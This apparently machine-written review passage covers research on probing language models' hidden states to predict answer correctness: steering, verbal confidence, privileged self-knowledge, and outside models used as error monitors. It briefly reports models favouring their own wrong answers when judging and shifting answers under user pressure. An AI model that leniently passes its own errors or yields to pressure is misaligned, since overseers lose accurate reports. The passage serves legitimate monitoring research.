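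The choice of token might explain why the two groups' results differ. Orgad and colleagues read the hidden state at the answer itself, where probes scored much higher than at the end of the response, while Yuan and colleagues used the last token of the solution. It may also be easier to recognise a right answer to a short factual question than a right solution to a competition problem. Both groups trained their probes on one answer per question, so that can't explain the difference.

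### Attempts to improve answers

Yuan and colleagues also asked the two models they tested to review their own solutions. Reviewing every solution lowered accuracy by three percentage points in both models. When the probe chose between the original and the revised solution, accuracy stayed the same. Asking for a revision only when the answer was wrong, as a perfect error detector would, raised accuracy by only one point, so the obstacle was the models' inability to correct their solutions.

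In their steering experiment, they changed the hidden state while the model was writing:

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's error direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. If α is 1, the formula removes the part of the hidden state along this direction. If α is 2, it reverses that part, so a state that pointed towards "error" now points towards "correct", and vice versa. At the highest setting, 8, the reversed part is seven times its original size. These stronger settings therefore do not push the model consistently towards correct reasoning, so it is unsurprising that the smaller model got worse at the highest one.

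Yuan and colleagues may also have steered along the wrong direction. They fitted the probe after rescaling every number in the hidden state, but the simplified code in their paper applies the probe's weights to the original numbers. If the full code does the same, the steering direction differs from the one the probe detects.

One result contradicts the paper's summary that all the interventions failed. On problems that the 7B model sometimes solved, subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47%. All the percentages for this model are consistent with a sample of 15 problems. If that was the sample size, correct answers rose from five to seven, and the sample is too small to show whether the method works.

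In the same experiment, replacing hidden states in wrong solutions with states from correct ones made the smaller model much worse. But inserting states can help when a model has to answer directly. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, 17% of the states taken from Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning recovered the answer when inserted, as did 28% of the states from Qwen 2.5 7B's reasoning. Insertion may work better here because a direct answer contains no half-written solution for the inserted state to conflict with.

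Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Confidence Manifold* that steering does work, but they derived their probe from answers the models read rather than wrote. TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, supplied both the right and wrong answers. This makes it a statement-truth probe, although the paper says it detects correctness.

They then steered Qwen2-7B-Instruct as it answered 617 other TruthfulQA questions, by adding a fixed multiple of the probe's direction ŵ to each hidden state. Unlike the formula above, this always pushes in the same direction. The error rate was 56% without steering, 52% with the strongest push towards "correct" and 61% with the strongest push towards "incorrect". Steering in random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. The pattern was the same in five other models.

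The four-point improvement is no larger than the best result of Yuan and colleagues, who drew the opposite conclusion. Cho and colleagues have better evidence, because they used more questions and compared the learned direction with random ones. The tasks also differ. When a question invites a misconception, the model may well have both the correct and the mistaken answer available, so a small intervention can change which one it gives, whereas a model that has produced a faulty derivation has no such alternative available.

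Cho and colleagues also removed the direction from the hidden states, after which the probes performed at chance. This shows that the probes depend on the direction, but not that the model's answers do. The probes also didn't always improve much on the model's output. On three ordinary question-answering datasets, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as probing its hidden states. The difference was large only on TruthfulQA, where asking the model gave 0.48 and probing the hidden states gave 0.93.

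Other steering results are mixed. *SelectTTRL* (2026) reports that moderate steering raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 30.00% to 33.33%, or one more problem out of 30. Stronger steering lowered accuracy, and the benefit on MATH-500 was smaller. In one example, steering turned a repetitive response that had run out of tokens into a short correct solution, so some of the effect may come from helping the model finish. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), models represented the relevant knowledge almost perfectly, but the most successful steering method gave no net gain at standard strength and corrected fewer than a quarter of the missed errors at high strength.

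Small samples make many of these results hard to interpret. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) describes a more careful procedure. It runs each problem with and without steering, counts the answers that steering changes from correct to incorrect, and uses 256 or 512 problems to choose which settings to test on about 16,000.

### What "diagnostic, not causal" can mean

Yuan and colleagues sum up their findings by calling the error signal "diagnostic, not causal". One possible meaning is that the signal can't be used to improve answers. Their experiments offer some support for this, but only for the methods they tried. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, left the hidden states alone and corrected the model's output probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Their probe predicts

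r = y − p

where p is the probability the model gives to an option and y is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if it is not. They add the prediction to p and choose again. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 63.1% to 73.5%, even though they had trained the probe on other datasets. The information in hidden states can therefore improve a final choice even if changing the hidden states does not.

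Steering towards "correct" might fail because the direction separates right solutions from wrong ones in general, so it contains no information about which answer to a particular question is right. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) instead used directions for specific answers. Its probes could read a model's eventual yes-or-no answer before the model began to reason, and steering towards the opposite answer changed the final answer more often than steering in unrelated directions did.

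The phrase can also mean that the model itself does not use the signal. A hidden state computed after the final answer cannot have influenced that answer, but the model may still use it later, for example to rate its confidence.

### How a model produces its stated confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found such a use of the hidden state just after the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), they gave Google's Gemma 3 27B trivia questions along with its own earlier answers. They followed each answer with a line break and a request, ending in a colon, for a confidence rating. The model could have computed its confidence at the line break, before processing the request, or only at the colon.

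The researchers tested this in several steps:

1. They steered the hidden state at the line break towards high or low confidence. The rating rose or fell accordingly, with the strongest effect at layers 21 to 25. At the colon, steering worked best later, at layers 30 to 35.
2. They replaced the answer with meaningless average values, which reduced the rating to the lowest level. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break partly restored the rating.
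3. They moved the state at the line break from a question with low confidence to one with high confidence. The rating fell, although the question and answer were unchanged.
4. They stopped the colon from receiving information directly from the question and answer, which had almost no effect. In a shorter prompt, cutting it off from the line break changed about 21% of the ratings.

The model thus seems to evaluate its answer automatically, store the result at the line break and retrieve it when asked. The stored result is more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%.

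Probes could also detect whether the answer was correct at positions where interventions had no effect on the rating. One such position was the token right after the line break, where steering did not change the rating. This is direct evidence that a successful probe may be reading a copy of the information that the model does not use for its rating.

The stored state also contains more than the rating expresses. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) let Gemma check its answers and then answer again, which raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. For 856 wrong answers that the model had changed, a probe on the state after the original answer predicted which of the new answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.614. The model's confidence and its other outputs did no better than chance. The probe's prediction is weak, but it suggests that the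 hidden state contains some information about whether the model can correct its error.

### Why stated confidence and probes disagree

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the directions of two kinds of probe in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One predicted how often the model would solve a problem in 50 attempts, so it measured expected success rather than whether a particular answer was correct. The other predicted the confidence the model would state if asked to rate the problem without solving it. Both probes read the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

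The two directions were almost perpendicular. Their cosine stayed below 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model encodes good information about its chances of being correct but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

However, perpendicular directions do not prove that the two kinds of information are separate. If the first two numbers in every hidden state were equal, a probe that uses only the first and a probe that uses only the second would have perpendicular directions but always give the same score. Finding the directions from differences between averages instead gave a cosine of up to 0.26 for the same kind of rating.

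When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, that cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", because solving the problem seems to disturb the rating. But their prompt asks for the rating first, and they read the hidden state before the model writes anything, so the wording of the prompt must be responsible, not the reasoning itself.

They also used the probe to correct the ratings, steering the model until its stated confidence on each problem was close to the probe's predicted chance of success. For Mistral-7B on MATH, the expected calibration error fell from 0.351 to 0.033. The steering clearly controls the rating, but the target came from a probe trained on labelled results. Any equally good estimate would have worked just as well, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had been ignoring its own knowledge.

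A model's stated confidence may track its willingness to commit to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, the models saw their answers again and decided whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know". Ratings in words, such as "almost certain", predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. Calibrated token probabilities predicted both about equally well in most cases.

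Kumaran then removed from the ratings everything that the token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. Four reasoning models also showed this gap between predicting the decision and predicting correctness. Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect how ready a model is to stand by its answer. This would explain why Qwen2.5-3B gave its wrong solutions an average of 4.55 out of 5 without concealing anything.

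A correctness probe's score can also stop tracking correctness. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained probes on models' first answers to short factual questions and applied them unchanged after the user had asked again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose for 79 of 80 questions on which the model repeated a wrong answer, while the model's stated confidence fell over the same conversations. The probe seemed to respond to the model repeating its answer, right or wrong. Results from Llama-3-8B gave some support for this, but the pattern did not hold on new questions in four other models.

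## Whether a model's own hidden states are needed to predict its success

A probe on Llama's hidden states might predict Llama's mistakes because those states contain information that no other model has, or because some questions are hard in a way that any model can detect. Privileged knowledge here means information about a model's correctness that is in its own hidden states and that another model cannot recover from the same input. The idea comes from philosophy. A person feels their own headache directly, while other people have to infer it from what they see and hear.

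For language models, the definition depends on which other model is used for comparison. The text and the model's weights determine every hidden state, so anyone with a copy of the weights could recompute them. In practice, researchers compare a model with a different one, often of similar size, and a stronger model might recover more information.

High accuracy from a model's own states does not establish privileged knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B learned from examples in its prompt to predict labels for new sentences, where the labels were computed from its own hidden states. Simple classifiers did at least as well using only the input embeddings, which represent the words before the first layer processes them, so success at this task does not show that the model has access to its own states. When the labels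 came from a probe trained on randomly shuffled categories, and so no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label.

A correctness probe could get a high AUROC from question difficulty alone. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which a model must outperform another model that has the same external information.

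### Probes on different models' states

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to correctness probes. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answered three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

To predict Llama's success, the researchers gave the questions to all three models and recorded the hidden states at the last token of each question, at every fifth layer. They trained separate linear probes on Llama's, Qwen's and Gemma's states, but all the probes had the same target labels, which recorded whether Llama's answer was correct. They did the same for the other two models. They also trained probes on an embedding model, which turns text into vectors but doesn't write answers. They then computed

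gap = AUROC from the model's own states − AUROC from the best other model's states

and averaged it over the layers.

On the full test sets, Llama's and Qwen's own hidden states had no clear advantage over other models' states in predicting success on factual questions. On mathematics, no model's own states had a clear advantage. Gemma's states predicted whether Gemma answered factual questions correctly slightly better than the other models' states did. But Gemma's states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' success, so they may simply represent questions better in general.

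### How agreement can hide private information

The models tend to fail on the same questions. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe on Gemma's states can therefore predict Llama's success fairly well just by predicting Gemma's.

An invented example shows how this can hide private information. Suppose Llama and Gemma agree on 80 of 100 questions. Llama's states contain a noisy private signal that correctly predicts Llama's success 80% of the time, whether or not the models agree. Gemma's states perfectly predict Gemma's success but contain nothing specific to Llama.

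| Questions | Number | Right predictions about Llama from Llama's states | Right predictions about Llama from Gemma's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right or both wrong | 80 | 64 | 80 |
| Only one model right | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| All questions | 100 | 80 | 80 |

The two probes tie over all 100 questions, which hides Llama's private signal. The signal shows up only on the 20 questions where one model is right and the other is wrong, because predicting Llama's success from Gemma's always fails on those questions.

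Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes only on questions where the models disagreed, but trained them on all questions. If they had retrained the probes on the disagreements, the Gemma probe could have learned to reverse its predictions. Llama is right on these questions exactly when Gemma is wrong, so the reversed probe would correctly predict Llama's success on all 20 questions without any private information about Llama.

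Looking only at disagreements also reduces the influence of question difficulty. Suppose that on some type of question Llama is right with probability p and Gemma with probability q, independently of each other. If exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is Llama are

p(1 − q) : q(1 − p)

When p and q are equal, the odds are even for both easy and hard questions, so difficulty no longer helps predict which model is right.

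### The advantage on factual questions

On the disagreements, each model's own states beat the best outside states in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The paper gives the size of this advantage as about 5%. This is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC that the model's own states close:

(own − other) / (1 − other)

The differences in AUROC itself are smaller. When the researchers added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to the comparison, the original three models' nine leads ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, and two were no longer statistically significant.

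These figures also imply that the probes did poorly on the disagreements. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the lead of 0.034 closes 6.8% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. The outside probe must therefore have scored about 0.50, which is chance, and Gemma's own probe about 0.53. By the same calculation, the own-state probes for the three models scored between 0.50 and 0.57 when averaged over layers. At the best layer, they scored between 0.53 and 0.59. Hidden states may contain more private information than these scores suggest, because probes trained on all questions probably rely mainly on how difficult a question is.

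Part of a model's measured advantage may also come from the outside probe doing worse than it otherwise would. In the invented example, random guesses would be right on about 10 of the 20 disagreements, but the Gemma probe is right on none because its information about Gemma's success misleads it. Ashuach and colleagues argue that a general shift towards harder questions would have hurt both probes equally, but this effect hurts only the outside one. The advantage would still be evidence of private information, though some of that information would be in the other model's states. A more direct test would train a probe on both models' states together and measure how much the model's own states add.

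The lead was close to zero in the early layers, appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the model, and grew from there. This fits the idea that the lead reflects whether this particular model has recalled the fact. However, much of the probes' overall success has a more general source. They kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance when the researchers reduced each factual question to its names and nouns.

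### Mathematics before and after the solution

On mathematics, a model's own states did not predict its success consistently better than another model's states, even on problems where the models disagreed. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school word problems, the other model's states did better at most layers, although any two of the original models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of the roughly 1,000 problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can detect.

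But their probes read the last token of the question, before the model has written any of its solution. By then, the model may already have recalled the answer to a factual question, or failed to. On a mathematics problem, it may still have up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning to write, and it has not yet made any mistakes in that reasoning. The difference between facts and mathematics may therefore partly reflect how much of the work is done by the end of the question. The result does not show what the hidden states contain after the model has made a mistake.

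Another model can also read a finished solution. A direct test would give the same solutions to the model that wrote them and to another model, then compare probes on their hidden states. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) provides indirect evidence. It recorded hidden states at the end of each reasoning step in solutions by Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. A small network was trained on these states to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem, so it could not rely on the problem's difficulty.

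When picking one of eight solutions, this network matched or beat a text-reading verifier more than 25 times its size in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. But a 7-billion-parameter model trained to grade mathematical reasoning from the text did better on the three harder datasets and about as well on GSM8K. Using the hidden states reduced the computation needed for checking, but the experiment gives no evidence that they contained information a strong verifier could not get from the text. The verifiers differed in both size and training, so this is not a matched test of privileged knowledge.

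Whether a probe beats an outside reader can depend on which reader is used. On the first set of logic questions, Kirin's probe only matched DeBERTa, but it beat a text classifier based on Qwen2.5-1.5B by 0.206 in AUROC. A comparison with the Qwen classifier alone would have suggested that the signal was available only from the hidden states. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), even a simple baseline with ten features of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state probes when models wrote their own answers.

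A model's hidden states can also reveal factual errors in finished text written by another model. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. Probes trained on one model reliably detected these inventions in other models' text. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), a linear probe on a separate "observer" model detected claims that contradicted or went beyond the source text, whichever model had written them.

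### Predictors trained on other models' records

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found little evidence of self-knowledge, whether or not the predictor was given the answer. They fine-tuned whole language models, rather than training probes, on about 10,000 answers by a target model, each labelled correct or incorrect. They then asked each fine-tuned model whether a new answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as its prediction. In another version, they gave the predictor only the question and had it predict whether the target would answer correctly. The table gives the AUROC for two large models on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

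| Predictor | Target | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

When the predictors were given Llama's answer as well as the question, Qwen predicted whether the answer was correct much better than Llama did. Qwen is the stronger model on MMLU, with 83.5% accuracy compared with Llama's 78.3%, so it more often produces the right answer and can compare Llama's with it. When the predictors were given only the question, the two models were much closer. Averaged over the two targets, self-prediction was ahead by about 0.01, which may be noise. But Xiao and colleagues did not separately analyze the questions on which the models disagreed, so agreement could have hidden a small private signal here too.

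Fine-tuning might damage whatever access a model has to its own knowledge, so the researchers also had five models judge their own and one another's answers without any training. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, but its AUROC was lower on its own answers (0.794) than on the other models' answers (0.819 to 0.844). One possible reason is that models are lenient towards their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without telling them who had written each answer. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had written the answer.

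Xiao and colleagues then trained a single copy of Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models. This general predictor had an AUROC of 0.867 for Qwen3-8B's own answers, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's record. It had eight times as much training data, which may explain much of the gain. The general predictor scored 0.876 for Phi-3-mini, whose answers it was not trained on, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained specifically on that model's answers.

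The general predictor performed almost as well without the name of the model whose answers it was assessing. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, training without the target model's name lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. The predictor's success seems to come mostly from subject knowledge and from learning which kinds of questions language models tend to get wrong.

### Carrying a probe from one model to another

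A probe trained on one model's hidden states usually fails on another's, even if the states have the same size, because each model arranges its information differently. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get around this with anchors, a fixed set of examples that every model processes. For each model, they join the hidden states from all layers into one long vector g. They then describe a new example x by the angle between its vector and the vector of each anchor aᵢ:

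rᵢ = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) )

With 300 anchors, every example becomes a list of 300 angles, in the same order for every model. A probe trained on one model's angles can therefore be applied unchanged to another's.

For mathematics, the probes used hidden states averaged over the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer would be correct. The average AUROC was 0.818 when a probe was trained and tested on the same model, and 0.752 when it was applied to another model. The cross-model average rose to 0.780 when the researchers chose the source model whose probe worked best on the other labelled models. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred probe scored 0.524, close to chance, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.787.

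A carried probe still reads the hidden states of the model it monitors, so its success does not show that another model's states would be enough. The probe could be detecting internal uncertainty, if several models represent it in a similar way. It could also be detecting question difficulty, if hard problems fall near the same anchors in each model. The failure on GPT-OSS-20B shows that the probe's rule does not fit that model, but an outside model might still be able to predict its mistakes.

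### Using a different model as the monitor

If the signal is public, people may be able to catch a model's errors without its hidden states by giving the same question and answer to a different model that they have tested and trust. This would also work when the monitored model's weights are secret. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) tested this on agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, token probabilities from an outside model predicted success with an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.788 for the agent's own assessment. This result does not show that a probe on the agent's hidden states is unnecessary, because such a probe might have done better than the agent's self-assessment.

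A public signal also makes a probe's success weaker evidence about what the monitored model knows. Suppose probes on Llama's and Gemma's states detect Llama's wrong answers equally well. Gemma's states played no part in producing those answers, so the Llama probe's success does not by itself show that Llama recognized its own mistakes.

The outside model has to be capable enough for the task. A smaller model may be enough to predict success before any answer exists. On the full factual test sets, Ashuach and colleagues could predict Qwen3-32B's success slightly better from the states of a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters than from its own. Judging a finished answer takes more knowledge of the subject. Xiao and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to judge the 27-billion-parameter model's answers to MMLU questions. The 4-billion-parameter model was right 79.4% of the time, compared with about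 78.8% for always predicting "correct". The 12-billion-parameter model reached 81.2%, and the 27-billion-parameter model, judging its own answers, reached 82.5%. If a model is more capable than any model people trust, its own hidden states may be the best available source for predicting its success, even if a stronger outside model could recover everything in them.

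## Correctness and the model's own judgement of its answer

After a model answers a question, researchers can ask it whether the answer is right. Its yes-or-no reply is called self-judgement. A yes counts as endorsing the answer and a no as rejecting it. Models endorse right answers more often than wrong ones, so a probe trained on correctness labels can score well by detecting whether the model will endorse an answer, even if it detects nothing else about correctness.

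The difference between whether an answer is correct and whether the model judges it correct matters most for mistakes that the model endorses. Asking the model won't reveal these mistakes, and neither will a probe that detects endorsement. Only conflict cases, where the model rejects a right answer or endorses a wrong one, can distinguish such a probe from one that detects correctness. In one conflict case, the model endorsed 197 as the answer to 14 × 14.

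### Sorting answers into four groups

Lu collected conflict cases from four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The questions were either mathematics problems or questions about which actor played a certain character in a film. The procedure had five steps:

1. Each model answered every question eight times, with some randomness.
2. Lu kept the questions that had at least one right and one wrong answer, and picked one of each at random.
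3. The model saw each answer again, followed by the question "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu compared its probabilities for "Yes" and "No".
4. Lu kept a pair only if the model was sure about both answers, which meant a probability of "Yes" of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3.
5. Lu recorded the hidden state at the last token of each answer, before the model had read the question about correctness.

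This gives four groups.

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

Comparing group A (correct answers the model judges correct) with group D (wrong answers it judges wrong) cannot show whether a probe detects correctness or the model's own judgement, because either kind of probe would score A above D. In the conflict cases, a probe that detects correctness should score group B (correct answers judged wrong) above group C (wrong answers judged correct), and a probe that detects the model's judgement should do the reverse.

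The group sizes depend heavily on how often a model endorses its own answers. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 93% of its right mathematics answers and 75% of its wrong ones, which put 1,719 answers in C and 168 in B. Llama-3.1-8B endorsed 33% of its right answers about films and 11% of its wrong ones, which put 293 answers in C and 1,853 in B.

### Three contrasts

Lu's probes are differences between average hidden states. If A, B, C and D stand for the average hidden state of each group, the three main directions are

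ordinary contrast: M = A − D

self-judgement contrast: J = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

correctness contrast: T = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

J compares endorsed with rejected answers, separately for right and wrong ones, and averages the two differences. T compares right with wrong answers, separately for endorsed and rejected ones. J and T add up to exactly M, the ordinary contrast, so M always mixes the two.

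Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the averages are A = (1, 2), B = (1, −2), C = (−1, 2) and D = (−1, −2). The first number depends only on correctness and the second only on endorsement. The ordinary contrast is A − D = (2, 4). It gives B a score of 2·1 + 4·(−2) = −6 and C a score of 2·(−1) + 4·2 = 6, so the wrong answer, C, scores higher than the correct one, B. The correctness contrast is (2, 0), which scores the correct answer higher, with B at 2 and C at −2.

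The ordinary contrast can still have a high AUROC. Suppose there are 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and the model endorses 80 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. The contrast is 10 for group A, 6 for C, −6 for B and −10 for D. Of the 10,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, it misranks only the 400 that compare B (right but not endorsed) with C (wrong but endorsed), so its AUROC is 0.96. The model's own verdict has an AUROC of 0.80. The contrast therefore adds a lot of information to the verdict, even though it gets every comparison between conflict cases wrong.

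### Results on four models

Lu computed the directions from one subject and applied them unchanged to conflict cases from the other. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the layers from 40% to 80% of the way through each model. The last column is for a direction found without the model's verdicts, by subtracting the average hidden state of wrong answers from that of right answers.

| Model | Source and test subject | Self-judgement contrast scores C above B | Correctness contrast scores B above C | Right-minus-wrong direction scores C above B |
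|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics to films | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films to mathematics | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics to films | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films to mathematics | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.567 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics to films | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films to mathematics | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.788 |
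| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics to films | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.874 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films to mathematics | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.686 |

The self-judgement contrast transferred in all eight cases, with scores from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness contrast scored between 0.167 and 0.441, worse than chance. A score of 0.222 means the correctness contrast ranked the wrong answer the model endorsed above the right answer it rejected 78% of the time.

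The last column is the most relevant to ordinary probes, because researchers usually train them on correctness labels alone. The directions in this column also ranked endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones in every case. The toy example shows how this can happen. If 80 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones are endorsed, subtracting the averages gives (2, 2.4). This direction scores B at −2.8 and C at 2.8, because it includes the difference in endorsement between right and wrong answers as well as the difference in correctness.

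### Tests within one subject

The correctness contrast usually fails even within a single subject, so separate correctness signals for mathematics and film facts are probably not the main reason it fails. When Lu tested each direction on new questions from the subject it came from, the correctness contrast scored below 0.5 in seven of eight cases, while the self-judgement contrast scored 0.649 to 0.915.

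Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics was the exception. Its correctness contrast ranked B above C with an AUROC of 0.693, and its self-judgement contrast ranked C above B with 0.652. Hidden states can therefore contain a correctness signal strong enough to outweigh the model's own judgement. But this signal did not carry over to films, where Lu found that the same model's mathematics contrast scored only 0.222.

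### Alternative explanations

Several controls left the main result in place. Lu measured it as the gap between the self-judgement contrast's score and the correctness contrast's score, which was 0.138 to 0.761 in the eight transfer tests:

- **Question difficulty.** Lu computed new directions from differences between the right and wrong answers to the same question. The gap was 0.130 to 0.748.
- **Fluency and length.** Removing the linear effects of the answer's average log-probability and its number of tokens left a gap of 0.180 to 0.751.
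- **Chance.** Shuffled labels and random directions produced gaps near zero. The real gap was outside their 95% range in every case.
- **Choice of answers.** A second random draw of answer pairs from Qwen2.5-7B gave gaps of 0.448 and 0.249, compared with 0.450 and 0.302 in the first.

Lu also applied the directions to MMLU exam questions and to TruthfulQA. Lu inserted each possible answer letter as the model's reply, rather than having the model write the answer, and asked for a verdict. In all 16 combinations of model, source and test, the self-judgement contrast scored above 0.5 and the correctness contrast scored below 0.5.

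A direction that only detects a tendency to say "yes" could produce this result. To check, Lu asked for the verdicts on these two datasets again as X or Y, and swapped the letters' meanings in half the prompts. The gap stayed positive in all 16 combinations, although four intervals included zero, all from MMLU tests with only 13 or 4 answers in group B.

### What a score below chance means

A correctness contrast that scores below chance can still contain information about correctness. The formulas for J and T imply that B − C = T − J, so the average score of B minus the average score of C, measured along T, is

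T·(B − C) = T·T − T·J

This is negative whenever the two contrasts point in similar enough directions and the endorsement difference is large enough. With the toy averages changed to A = (1, 4), B = (1, −2), C = (−1, 2) and D = (−1, −4), the correctness contrast is (2, 2), and it scores the groups at 10, −2, 2 and −10. It still scores the endorsed wrong answer above the rejected right one (2 against −2), but it scores right answers above wrong ones among both endorsed answers (10 against 2) and rejected answers (−2 against −10).

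Lu's supplementary results show the same pattern. They come from a regression on all four groups, which compares answers to the same question:

score = question effect + β₁·o + β₂·s + β₃·o·s

Here o is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and s is 1 for an endorsed answer and −1 for a rejected one. For the transferred correctness contrast, β₁ ranged from 0.10 to 0.23, with every interval above zero, and β₂ ranged from 0.35 to 0.69. The score therefore rises with correctness when endorsement is held fixed, but it rises more with endorsement.

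The useful comparison for catching mistakes that the model endorses is between A and C, where the verdict is always yes. The coefficients imply that right answers score higher than wrong ones here by 2(β₁ + β₃), which is only about 0.03 to 0.53 standard deviations. In most of the eight cases, this contrast would add little to asking the model whether its answer is correct.

Other kinds of probe may do better. In the original toy example, the first number separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and a logistic regression trained on all four groups would learn to use it alone. A difference of averages still uses the second number, because it doesn't weight the numbers by reliability. Most of the correctness probes in the literature are regressions or neural networks, and Lu tested neither. The result shows that a probe can have a high overall AUROC while mainly detecting endorsement, but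 it doesn't show that all of these probes do so.

The data are also highly selected. Of the 5,549 mathematics questions, OLMo-3-7B gave both a right and a wrong answer to 1,584, and only 362 pairs passed the confidence filter. The data therefore exclude questions that a model always gets wrong, and the results don't show how often conflict cases occur in ordinary use. All the models have at most 14 billion parameters. Lu didn't intervene on the hidden states, so the results cannot show whether a model uses the self-judgement direction to reach its verdict.

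### How the verdict itself can mislead

A model may give the wrong verdict even though its output probabilities contain useful information. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Qwen3-0.6B judged 1,200 conclusions, half of which followed from the given premises. It said yes every time. But the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" was usually larger for valid conclusions. Ranking the conclusions by this difference gave an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for a probe. Changing how large the difference had to be to count as a yes raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

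If researchers sorted this model's verdicts into Lu's four groups, every invalid conclusion would be in C and B would be empty. Many of these apparent conflicts would disappear if the cut-off moved. The same may be true of the 1,853 right answers about films that Llama rejected, since it rejected most right answers and most wrong ones. However, the cut-off can't explain Lu's main result. Every answer in C had a probability of "yes" of at least 0.7 and every answer in B had at most 0.3, so the model rated the wrong answers in C above the right answers in B regardless of the cut-off.

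To test whether a probe adds anything to self-judgement, researchers should therefore compare it with the model's probability of "yes" as well as its verdict. In the experiment with logical conclusions, this comparison removed most of the probe's advantage. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the model's yes-or-no scores. But on the 82 conclusions that Qwen3-4B misjudged, a logistic-regression probe trained on other kinds of argument gave the right verdict 63% of the time. This shows that a trained probe can be right when the model's verdict is wrong, although the model was given these conclusions and did not generate them.

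A correctness probe can also become a worse predictor than self-judgement during a conversation. Tran compared the two on trivia answers by Qwen2.5-7B, measuring self-judgement as the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked about its answer. On first answers, they predicted correctness about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.848 for the probe and 0.852 for self-judgement. The user then told the model that it was wrong and suggested an incorrect answer. On the model's new answers, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.649, while that of self-judgement was 0.862.

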